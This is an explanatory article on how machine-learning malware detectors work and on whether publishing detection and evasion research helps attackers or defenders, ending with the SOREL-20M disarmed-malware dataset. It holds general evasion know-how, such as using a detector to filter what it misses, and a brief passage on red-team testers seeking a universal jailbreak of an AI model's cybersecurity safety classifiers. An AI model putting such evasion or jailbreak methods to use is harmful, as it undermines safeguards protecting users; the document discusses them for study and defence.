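# Dual-Use Risk in Machine-Learning Malware Research

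## How machine learning detects malware, and why the knowledge serves both sides

Malware is software written to harm a computer, its user or its owner. It includes viruses, which copy themselves into other programs; worms, which spread on their own; spyware, which steals passwords and other private data; and ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to tell such programs from harmless ones since the 1990s, and commercial antivirus products now use trained models alongside older methods. But explaining how to recognise malware also reveals what detectors look for, and some of the models in this field can produce code as well as classify it. Researchers must therefore decide, each time they publish, how much of their work to release.

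### From signatures to trained detectors

A detector is a program that classifies a file, or its behaviour once it runs, as malicious or harmless. For a long time most detectors relied on signatures. An analyst studied a piece of malware, picked out a pattern that identified it and added the pattern to a list. The antivirus program then compared every new file with the list. This works well against known malware but fails when the pattern changes.

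Malware authors constantly change their code. A variant is a changed version of existing malware that does the same thing. Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that even a single variant may circulate as several files with different fingerprints but practically identical functions. Conficker, a malware family widespread in 2008 and 2009, went through five major revisions. Some malware automatically alters its own appearance as it spreads or runs.

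Malicious files also appear too quickly for anyone to write signatures by hand. The security company Kaspersky counted an average of 467,000 a day in 2024, a figure that Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) cite in *Bytes to Threats*. An expert often needs around ten hours to characterise one malicious file, according to research that Raff and Nicholas review.

Antivirus companies responded with heuristics, or rules of thumb about suspicious traits, and then with machine learning. To build a trained detector, developers collect many files labeled "malicious" or "harmless", turn each file into a set of measurements called features, and use a learning algorithm to find the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. The aim is a model that also works on files it was not trained on. Lists of known files, good or bad, are of limited use because most applications are rare. In one study of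 100 million machines, 94% of applications were unique to a single machine.

The labels may be unreliable. Most come from existing antivirus products because manual labelling is slow. In *EMBER2024*, a public dataset covering 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did after a later scan. They discarded everything in between. Raff and Nicholas warn that discarding such files, a common practice, inflates accuracy because the files on which products disagree are probably the hardest and most important ones. They also report that many researchers gathered their harmless files from a fresh installation of Windows, and that the resulting models learned to detect the words "Microsoft Windows".

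### Examining a file and watching it run

Static analysis examines a file without running it. A static detector may use the file's headers, readable text, machine instructions or raw bytes. The check is quick and safe, so a computer can apply it before the user opens the file. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent detector that takes the list of operating-system functions a Windows program declares it will use, such as those for opening files or sending data over a network, and passes it to a small neural network. In tests on more than 190,000 files, it reached 95.35% accuracy. But the declared list can be incomplete, because a program may look up more functions after it starts. A packed program also keeps its real contents compressed or encrypted until it runs, so a static detector can examine little of them.

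Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage, and records which files change, which network connections open, and which requests the program makes to the operating system. Encryption on disk protects malware less from this method, because the program has to unpack itself to act. Dynamic analysis requires computing time and upkeep, and some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and stays inactive if it finds them. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), researchers interviewed people about scanning a public repository of Python software. The interviewees considered it unrealistic to run submitted code at all, because of the security work a safe sandbox would require.

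### Programs as sequences

Both kinds of analysis can produce an ordered list: the bytes in a file, the instructions in its code, or the requests a running program makes to the operating system. Order and context carry information that a simple count of items would lose. For example, reading a file, encrypting it and deleting the original are each ordinary operations, but that sequence repeated across a whole disk looks like ransomware.

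A sequence model is trained on ordered items. The most familiar kind is the language model, which is trained on text or code. *Exploring LLMs for Malware Detection* (Al-Karaki, Khan and Omar, 2024) explains that a language model breaks its input into small units called tokens, turns each token into numbers that capture something of its meaning and position, and relates the tokens to one another. The tokens can be machine instructions instead of English words.

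Acarturk, Sirlanci and colleagues (2021), in *Malicious Code Detection*, ran a few hundred malicious and harmless Windows programs, recorded the instructions each one executed, and modelled the two sets of recordings as though they were two natural languages. When the model classified one instruction at a time, it was right in 87.51% of cases and wrongly flagged 18.34% of the harmless instructions. When it classified basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions that execute together, accuracy rose to 99.26% and false alarms fell to 2.62%. The improvement shows that context helps, but these percentages are for fragments of code, so they do not give the share of *files* that the method would classify correctly.

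Demirci's (2021) master's thesis, *Static Malware Detection Using Stacked Bi-Directional LSTM*, found a similar gap without running the programs. It treated each instruction as a sentence and each program's code section as a document. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 98.3% on documents and 70.4% on sentences. Demirci and Acarturk later trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on unlabelled instructions to capture what *SBAN* (2025), a paper about a dataset of software code, describes as the underlying "language" of malware. *EarlyMalDetect* (2024) tuned the same language model to predict which requests a program will make next, so that a detector could stop malware before it does damage.

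The choice of model seems to matter little for separating malicious files from harmless ones. *A Structured State Space Sequence Model for Multi-Class Classification of Malware* (2026) compares six types of neural network, and all of them exceeded 97% accuracy on this task. Larger differences appeared only when the models had to name the ransomware family, where the best type had an averaged F1 score of 89% and most of the others scored about 75%.

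All these models learn what malware typically looks like in the training data, which can differ from what makes it harmful. Eljamal and Hendawi trained a model on raw bytes and then sorted its errors by how random each file's contents appeared. Compression and encryption both make a file look random, and both have legitimate uses. Among the most random files, the model missed almost no malware (0.08%) but raised false alarms on 14.24% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned to treat randomness itself as a sign of malware.

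### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A detector usually gives each file a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which a file counts as malware. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. To judge how far to trust an alarm, the operator needs both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all files that are malicious.

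Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's detector checks a million new files a month, 1,000 of them malicious. The company can choose a lenient threshold, which catches 98% of the malicious files and flags 2% of the harmless ones, or a strict one, which catches 80% and flags 0.01%.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught (of 1,000) | 980 | 800 |
| Malicious files missed | 20 | 200 |
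| False alarms (from 999,000 harmless files) | 19,980 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.7% | 89% |

The lenient setting sounds excellent and is close to useless. Staff would face more than 600 false alarms a day, and about 95 of every 100 alarms would concern a harmless file. They would soon ignore the detector or switch it off. The strict setting misses ten times as much malware, yet it produces alarms that people can act on. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

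*d p* / (*d p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about intrusion detection systems and concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits their performance.

Published test results can hide how many alarms would be false on a real network, because test collections often contain a far higher proportion of malware. Eljamal and Hendawi tested their model on 30,233 files, of which 17,211 were malicious. It missed 245 of the malicious files and raised false alarms on 253 of the harmless ones (1.94%), so more than 98% of its alarms were correct. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues,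 2021) cites figures that put the ratio of harmless to malicious files on real networks at about 80 to 1. If the model's error rates stayed the same at that ratio, only about 39% of its alarms would be correct.

This is why companies that deploy detectors ask for such low false alarm rates. Nguyen and colleagues put the usual ceiling at 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. The interviewees in the Python study wanted a rate of effectively zero. Detectors held to such strict limits miss a lot of malware. At a false alarm rate of 0.001%, on a very large collection from the security company Sophos, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that earlier methods would catch 69% of malware. Their own best approach, which combines several models and accounts for their uncertainty, caught 80%, still missing one malicious file in five. They also found that earlier researchers had usually picked the threshold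 using the test files themselves, which no one can do in practice, and that some published detection rates were very inaccurate as a result.

A detector that performs well on average can also be weak against malware that other detectors have missed. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard detector that caught 94.48% of the malware in their ordinary test set at a false alarm rate of 1%. They then tested it on 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had failed to flag when the files were first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many products at once. The detector's score fell from 0.997 to 0.572 on a measure that combines detection with the correctness of alarms, where 1 is perfect. Part of the drop occurred because the second test had a much lower ratio of malicious to harmless files. But that ratio was even lower in a third test, on malware families absent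 from the training data, and the detector still scored 0.899. Most of the drop must therefore come from the files themselves.

### What the impossibility result means

Some error is unavoidable in principle as well. Fred Cohen, one of the first people to study computer viruses formally, showed that no algorithm can recognise every virus without ever making a mistake (Cohen 1984, *Cure of Computer Viruses*). If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then does nothing if the verdict is "virus" and spreads if the verdict is "harmless". The detector would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

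Selçuk, Orhan and Batur note in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that another researcher found a small gap in this version of the proof, which does not rule out a detector that is itself a virus. Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer that question for all programs. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans explains the link by taking any program, preventing it from making lasting changes to files, and attaching a virus that starts only when the program finishes. The combination behaves like a virus if and only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

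The result applies to trained models as much as to signature lists, because both are algorithms. Any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program. It can avoid misses by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing, but it cannot avoid both.

Despite this theorem, a detector can still be right nearly all of the time, as Evans stresses. The proof covers every program that anyone could write, and it gives no error rate for the files that people actually encounter. It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Selçuk and colleagues review versions of the problem that limit the length of the virus, or the time and memory available to it. These versions are solvable, although no known method is fast in the worst case. The misses described in the previous section have more ordinary causes, such as unrepresentative training data, new malware families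 and the need to limit false alarms. Better data and models can reduce these misses.

Cohen concluded that any particular virus can be detected, but that no detection scheme works against every virus. David Chess and Steve White later qualified the first claim by showing that, in theory, certain self-changing viruses have no error-free detector, even after an analyst has studied them completely. Cohen accepted that a useful detector would miss some viruses and flag some innocent programs. He suggested looking for events that are rare in normal use and reporting them when they exceed a threshold, but recognized that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

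### Why a detector informs both sides

The simplest way detection research can help an attacker is by revealing what defenders measure. The EMBER2024 feature format, for example, describes a Windows file with 2,568 numbers, and its documentation explains where they come from. Researchers need that openness to compare their methods, but a malware author can read the same documentation and learn which traits may attract attention. How much this helps depends on the trait. Some are unrelated to what the malware does and easy to change, while others are tied to its purpose. Publishing the features also lets other defenders find out which traits are easy to change. To measure how well a detector resists evasion, defenders have to try to make it classify malware as harmless. Brahimi and colleagues, for instance, tried three evasion strategies against their own detector and reported that it resisted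 them.

Anyone who can run a detector can check whether it would flag a given file. Administrators do this before they install software, and a malware author can do it to decide whether a file is ready to release. The 6,315 files that every product on VirusTotal initially missed show that malware can evade detection, but not that its authors tested it beforehand, since products may miss a file simply because it is new.

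Generation is the third link, and it applies only to some models. A classifier like the one in *Delphi Scanner* takes in a list of functions and puts out a probability that the file is malicious. It cannot write anything. A language model works differently, because it estimates how likely each item is, given the items before it. Multiplying those estimates gives the probability of a whole sequence:

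P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

A model that estimates which request a program will make next can help a defender judge whether a sequence of requests looks more like known malware or ordinary software. The same estimates let the model generate new sequences by repeatedly picking a likely next request. *EarlyMalDetect* relies on this ability for a protective purpose. Turning a plausible list of requests into a working program that does harm takes much more, and a model of this kind does not do it. Large language models trained on source code come closer, so deciding what to release is a more pressing issue for detectors built on them.

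Joyce and colleagues sampled papers that cite the first EMBER dataset, released publicly in 2018, and sorted them by topic with help from a language model. Defensive work made up 36.2% of the sample and offensive work, such as evasion, 18.1%. The rest covered surveys, other datasets and learning methods. EMBER's creators had expected both defensive and offensive uses. These figures don't measure misuse, because academics publish evasion studies largely to expose weaknesses, and criminal use of the dataset would not show up in citations.

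### Dual use, and three things a researcher can publish

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends, whatever its maker intended and however much one use outweighs the other. A detector that saves thousands of users for each attacker it helps is still dual-use. Calling research dual-use raises the question of whether to publish it but does not settle it, and researchers have long disagreed about whether publication favours attackers or defenders.

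Research can release findings, data or working tools, and how much it helps attackers or defenders depends largely on which it releases. Findings are a paper's claims and explanations, such as Nguyen and colleagues' result that combining similar models improves detection when false alarms must be very rare. Anyone who wants to use a finding still has to build something. Data are the collections that others use to train and test models, ranging from tables of measurements, which cannot infect anything, to actual malware files. Working tools are programs that can already detect or alter malware, and they require the least skill to use. Researchers call the data, code, models and other material behind a paper its artifacts.

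A single project may release some of these and withhold others. Joyce and colleagues published their findings, the measurements and labels for all 3.2 million files, 14 trained models and the code to build a similar dataset, but not the files themselves. For the harmless files, they cited legal restrictions on sharing rather than danger, and Raff and Nicholas trace the same restriction in the first EMBER dataset to copyright. Researchers with access to VirusTotal can download the original files from it using the code that Joyce and colleagues provide, but Raff and Nicholas note that a small research group may not be able to afford a subscription.

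## The argument over whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders can read the same paper, so its effect on security depends on what each side can do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to assess that effect for AI research in general. They ask only whether publishing a piece of research, on balance, increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They set aside accidents and the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so research that looks bad by their measure may still be worth publishing.

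### What decides who gains

Publication gives attackers little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from another group. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Publication also helps attackers only if they read the research and can use it. Some never look at research papers, and a paper that explains a principle may still leave them with months of building to do. Defensive knowledge also varies in how easily it can be turned into an attack. As an easy case, Shevlane and Dafoe give a detection system whose design attackers study in order to avoid it.

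Publishing a paper most helps attackers who can follow it but could not have made the discovery on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone." Which attackers fall within it depends on what the researchers release. Code is most useful to attackers who lack the skill to rebuild it from the paper, and a trained model is most useful to those who cannot afford to train one.

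Defenders, like attackers, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it, in which case publishing helps them little. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many people start working on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it. Weaknesses built into the way a system works are usually harder to fix than superficial ones. A website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once, but a weakness in door locks lasts until each building's owner replaces them.

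Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon publish the same result, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore both considerations when deciding whether to publish, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Why lessons from software flaws may not carry over

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the maker, waits for a patch and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this well-established custom often favours defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because software has a constant supply of flaws.

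Publishing some other kinds of knowledge does little to help defenders. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock system. He acknowledged that the only simple, completely effective countermeasure was to give up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

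Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had adopted conclusions from computer security without checking whether the conditions behind them held in AI. OpenAI described its delayed release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term. People who favoured faster release also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat, and then published it. The team argued that malicious groups could easily build their own, that defenders need to know the attack, and that secrecy offers poor protection.

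Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. A detector for synthetic speech might help, but a company using one would have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They reason from the general properties of the two fields rather than from counts of incidents, so how well their conclusion applies to a particular line of research depends on how closely it fits those properties.

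### How the argument fits malware detectors

Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning fits malware detection only in part. The social argument, on which they rely most, hardly applies, because nobody has to give up a useful habit when a detector misses a variant. The detector's maker can retrain the model and send it out as an update, so a fix can spread about as easily as a software patch.

Retraining a detector may not fully fix its weakness. If a program fails to check the length of its input, a programmer can add the check and confirm that the flaw is gone. A trained detector has no faulty line to correct, because its weakness comes from the patterns it learned. The model described earlier, for example, had learned to treat randomness as a sign of malware. Retraining on missed files teaches the detector about those files, but it may still rely on traits that a malware author can change. The author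 may then find another change that works, and later training on different data could weaken the earlier correction. The maker also cannot flag everything that resembles the missed files, because it has to limit false alarms.

The closest evidence in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper concerns text rather than malware. Grover's makers filtered out the fake articles that their detector caught and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector recovered when they trained it on many of these remaining articles, which Shevlane and Dafoe compare to a vaccine. The result supports both sides, because attackers can use a detector to select what it misses, and retraining can help once defenders have enough examples. Shevlane and Dafoe nonetheless count the attackers' ability to filter in this way as a reason against making a detector freely available. The result does not show how long a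 malware detector would remain effective after retraining, which could be measured only through repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

It is also hard to say in general whether malware authors would have found a weakness anyway. Those who can run a detector can look for its weaknesses by trial and error, so a paper may mainly save them time. But they might not discover that way why a whole class of detectors fails, which a paper can explain. Among defenders, a large antivirus company may have staff who could make the same discovery, while a volunteer project probably depends on published work.

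Because of these differences, it is more useful to compare forms of release, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend, than to reach a single verdict on publishing. A general account of a weakness can prompt many detector makers to test their own products. A finished evasion tool makes that test easier to run, but it also helps attackers who could not have built one. Researchers can publish the general account and share the tool privately, or put extra work into a defensive tool and release that.

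### What secrecy costs defenders

One argument for publishing is that defenders cannot judge a detector that no outsider has attacked. Its maker may report excellent results because the tests were easy. Nguyen and colleagues could expose inaccurate detection rates because earlier researchers had described how they chose their thresholds. If those methods had stayed secret, customers would have gone on trusting the reported rates.

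Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made a version of this argument when his team released a language model in 2019. He accepted that such models pose dangers but held that researchers need access to them to build protections. Sophos also favored openness when it released ten million disabled malware samples. Peter Swire, a legal scholar whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, gives a more general reason why openness can suit software. Flaws in widely available code are hard to keep secret, and learning about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army gains much less by publishing the locations of its land mines, because outsiders can teach it little about them. A malware detector on sale to the public is more like the software in Swire's comparison, because attackers can examine it whether or not researchers publish.

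Secrecy can also serve purposes other than public safety. Grooten (2018), in *We need to continue the debate on the ethics and perils*, recalls that Ronald Prins, then at the Dutch security company Fox-IT, was criticized over malware called Regin. Prins had said in 2014 that Fox-IT published nothing about Regin because it did not want to interfere with American and British intelligence operations. Grooten accepts that ethical concerns keep some malware research unpublished, and wants the industry to discuss those concerns openly. If researchers don't explain why they withhold their work, outsiders cannot tell whether they are being cautious or protecting commercial or political interests.

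This argument is strong against complete secrecy but weaker against selective sharing. A researcher can give an evasion tool to antivirus makers, who can then test their products without any criminal reading the code. Selective sharing disadvantages defenders who are not on the distribution list and scientists who want to check the result. The harm depends on who runs the list and how many people it leaves out.

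### Marginal risk

Both sides need a way to measure what a release changes. One measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already cause. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a test for the marginal risk of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Open models are large general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download.

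The harm done by releasing an evasion tool depends on what attackers could already do without it. Suppose that 30 of 100 criminal groups can already get malware past a certain detector. A researcher then releases an evasion tool, and the number rises to 40. An evaluator who tests only what people can do with the tool will report that 40 groups are dangerous, but the release added only 10 of them and may have saved the original 30 some time. If the detector's maker uses the tool to find and repair the weakness, the final number could fall below 30.

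Kapoor and colleagues ask an evaluator to go through six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens already.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the harm.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies might still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it.

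The answer also depends on what the evaluator compares publication with. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with the world as it is or with a more restricted release. An evasion tool may add little to what criminals can already buy, yet posting it on a public website may still be noticeably riskier than sharing it with a few verified researchers. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a restricted release is safe, because its safeguards may fail.

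Judging a paper by its marginal risk conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to disregard the existing literature. Suppose ten papers each make evasion slightly easier. Every author can truthfully report a low marginal risk, because earlier papers have already raised the baseline, yet together the papers may have helped attackers a great deal. A rule for the whole field would account for this combined effect. But a lone researcher who follows such a rule while everyone else publishes loses the benefits of openness and prevents very little harm. Marginal risk is therefore the better guide to an isolated decision, but a poor guide for a conference or funder whose rules cover hundreds of papers.

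Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance. Within about two years, a restricted model was finding thousands of such flaws, so their estimate is no longer current. It also did not cover malware creation, which they wrote needs a separate analysis, and they added that researchers too often lump different cyber threats together.

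*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain a downloaded model and weaken its safety protections.

### Proposals for review before publication

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, urged AI researchers to take dual use seriously and to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on. It also recommended adopting good practice from computer security "where applicable". Two years later, Dafoe, one of the report's 26 authors, examined that qualification in his paper with Shevlane.

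When Brundage and colleagues wrote about publication risks, machine-learning researchers commonly posted their papers online, often with code. Brundage and colleagues suggested that work on digital security, or on ways of fooling trained models, might first go through a risk assessment to decide how open it should be. Malware evasion is both kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues left open whether such a requirement would be premature and who would carry out the assessment. Conferences have since taken on part of this role. USENIX Security, for example, has rules on ethics statements and shared code.

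Brundage and colleagues also proposed two ways to share a capability without publishing everything behind it. Under central access, a provider runs the model on its own computers, and customers send it requests without holding a copy. Under selective sharing, researchers give sensitive results only to people and organisations that meet set conditions, such as good information security. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of offensive security research that uses AI.

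Brundage and colleagues thought restrictions on code alone were unlikely to succeed fully, because some people would not comply and a well-funded group could steal the code. Limiting less capable attackers was a more realistic goal. They also warned against citing misuse as an excuse when the real motive is commercial advantage, and asked anyone who restricts access to give their reasons in public.

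A later proposal used biology as a model for deciding which research needs scrutiny. In 2007 an American advisory board listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve special attention, including those that make a disease agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to detect. Scientists call such work dual-use research of concern. The debate intensified in 2012, after researchers altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They said the work would help protect public health, and critics replied that it had created a new danger. A freeze on US federal funding for such work lasted until 2017.

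In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) rewrote the seven categories for language models. Several of the new versions apply directly to malware, covering models that strengthen cyberattacks, disguise malicious code from security systems, lower the cost of an attack or produce new malicious code. They recommend running standard tests for deliberate abuse, having independent testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publishing the results alongside the model. They do not want to ban research that falls into a category.

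Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that the label should apply to research on powerful generative AI in general. This makes the scheme too broad to help a reviewer choose between a language model trained to recognise malware and one trained to disguise it, since both would carry the label. The biological guidelines also had practical problems. They asked scientists to imagine scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", and Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the guidelines had little lasting effect on science. Governments could enforce rules in biology through research funding, but they have less of this leverage over large language models, because private companies pay for most of them. Heavy paperwork would also most burden small or little-known research teams.

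### Staged access from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2, releasing it in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's account. OpenAI built four versions and in February 2019 released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate online abuse. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, nine months after the first.

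During the delay, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to GPT-2, some under a legal agreement, to study detection, bias and misuse by extremists. It also monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment. Its staff found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no sign that anyone was writing code to do so. Meanwhile, students elsewhere rebuilt the model. One in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, while two at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that outsiders could rebuild the model.

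OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is often cited in arguments about openness, but it offers limited evidence for either side. Low misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model had never been very dangerous. Forum monitoring also misses the most capable groups, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. The replications do show that withholding a model delays access for only a limited time once its design is public. OpenAI also could not reverse any stage of the release, because it had published the weights themselves.

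In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not generally release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic 2026, *Project Glasswing*). The model had found thousands of severe, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to large technology and security companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let software makers test their products before attackers had similar help, according to Bloomberg Law (2026, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*). Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary to him (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*).

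Such a head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws in time, which is Shevlane and Dafoe's point about whether a fix can spread. By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. The slow part was now checking, reporting and patching them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

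In that announcement, dated June 2, Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and said its new safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that access had expanded from a handful of organisations to general use in less than three months.

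Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, a less capable model answers it instead. Like malware detectors, these classifiers face a trade-off between missing threats and raising false alarms. Anthropic set them to be cautious, so they also flag harmless requests, though they intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards for all kinds of requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. For approved defenders, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

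Anthropic then suspended both models and later restored them. In late June it regained US government permission to give selected organisations access to Mythos, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Meanwhile, security leaders called for an end to export controls on models of this class, arguing that limited access puts defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). By October, Anthropic had set up three levels of access, and security professionals could apply for the level that matched their work.

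Anthropic could tighten, suspend and restore access to the models because they ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Researchers who post a dataset or source code cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

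## SOREL-20M: releasing ten million disabled malware samples

In December 2020 Sophos and ReversingLabs, a company that collects and analyses malicious files, published SOREL-20M, a dataset covering about 20 million Windows programs. Roughly half of the programs were malware, and the companies also released those 9,919,251 files after disarming them, which means altering each one so that it would not run. Joyce and colleagues describe SOREL-20M as the first large labelled dataset to include disarmed malware.

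Besides the disabled malware files, the release includes measurements and labels for all 20 million programs, tags for 11 traits such as ransomware or spyware, ten trained detectors, and the code used to train them (Harang and Rudd, 2020, *SOREL-20M*). According to AWS's official listing, *Sophos/ReversingLabs 20 Million malware detection dataset*, anyone can download the collection without signing in, subject to terms of use.

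### Why researchers wanted a shared collection

Most researchers tested their malware detectors on private data, so readers could not tell whether one detector was better than another or had only been tested on easier files. *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset*, Sophos AI's announcement of the release, explains why the data was kept private: labelled samples are expensive, many programs are someone's intellectual property, and sharing malware means giving it to strangers. Researchers who could not pay a commercial supplier often worked with very small collections. In image recognition, by contrast, teams had compared their methods on the same public pictures for years, and Sophos AI credited much of that field's progress to this practice.

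*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) gives two examples of how private data had held back the field. PE-Miner, a much-cited detector from 2009, has never been properly compared with later work because its developers kept their harmless files and some of its features confidential. Adobe released a free malware classifier but not its training data. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their own test files, it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones. They could not tell whether the training data had been unrepresentative or had become outdated.

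The EMBER dataset was the first serious attempt at a common test for malware detectors. It described 1.1 million files, which Harang and Rudd thought was too few because companies train their detectors on tens or hundreds of millions. A basic detector also scored above 0.999 out of 1 on EMBER, which left little room for a better one to stand out.

The size of the test set matters most when false alarms have to be very rare. A detector with a false alarm rate of *f* should produce about *nf* false alarms on *n* harmless files. Chance typically shifts that count by about its square root, so the measured rate has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(*nf*). The table shows this uncertainty for the 100,000 harmless test files in EMBER and the 2,834,441 in SOREL-20M.

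| False alarm rate | Expected false alarms in EMBER | Expected false alarms in SOREL-20M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 (±10%) | 2,834 (±2%) |
| 0.01% | 10 (±32%) | 283 (±6%) |
| 0.001% | 1 (±100%) | 28 (±19%) |

At the strictest false-positive rate, 0.001%, EMBER would give a researcher only one false alarm to judge by, so Nguyen and colleagues needed SOREL-20M to make the estimates described earlier.

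The release made it possible to compare detectors fairly, but researchers have been slow to use it for that. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used SOREL-20M to test detectors trained on other collections. They also reviewed earlier work and found that most researchers still evaluated their detectors mainly on datasets they had built themselves.

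### Extracted features or whole files

EMBER provides each file's measurements, its label and a fingerprint that identifies the original, but not the program itself. Anderson and Roth, who then worked at the security company Endgame, left the programs out partly because of the copyright problem mentioned earlier and because VirusTotal's terms prohibited sharing files obtained there. They also worried about promoting a large collection of live malware to machine-learning researchers who had never had to handle it safely.

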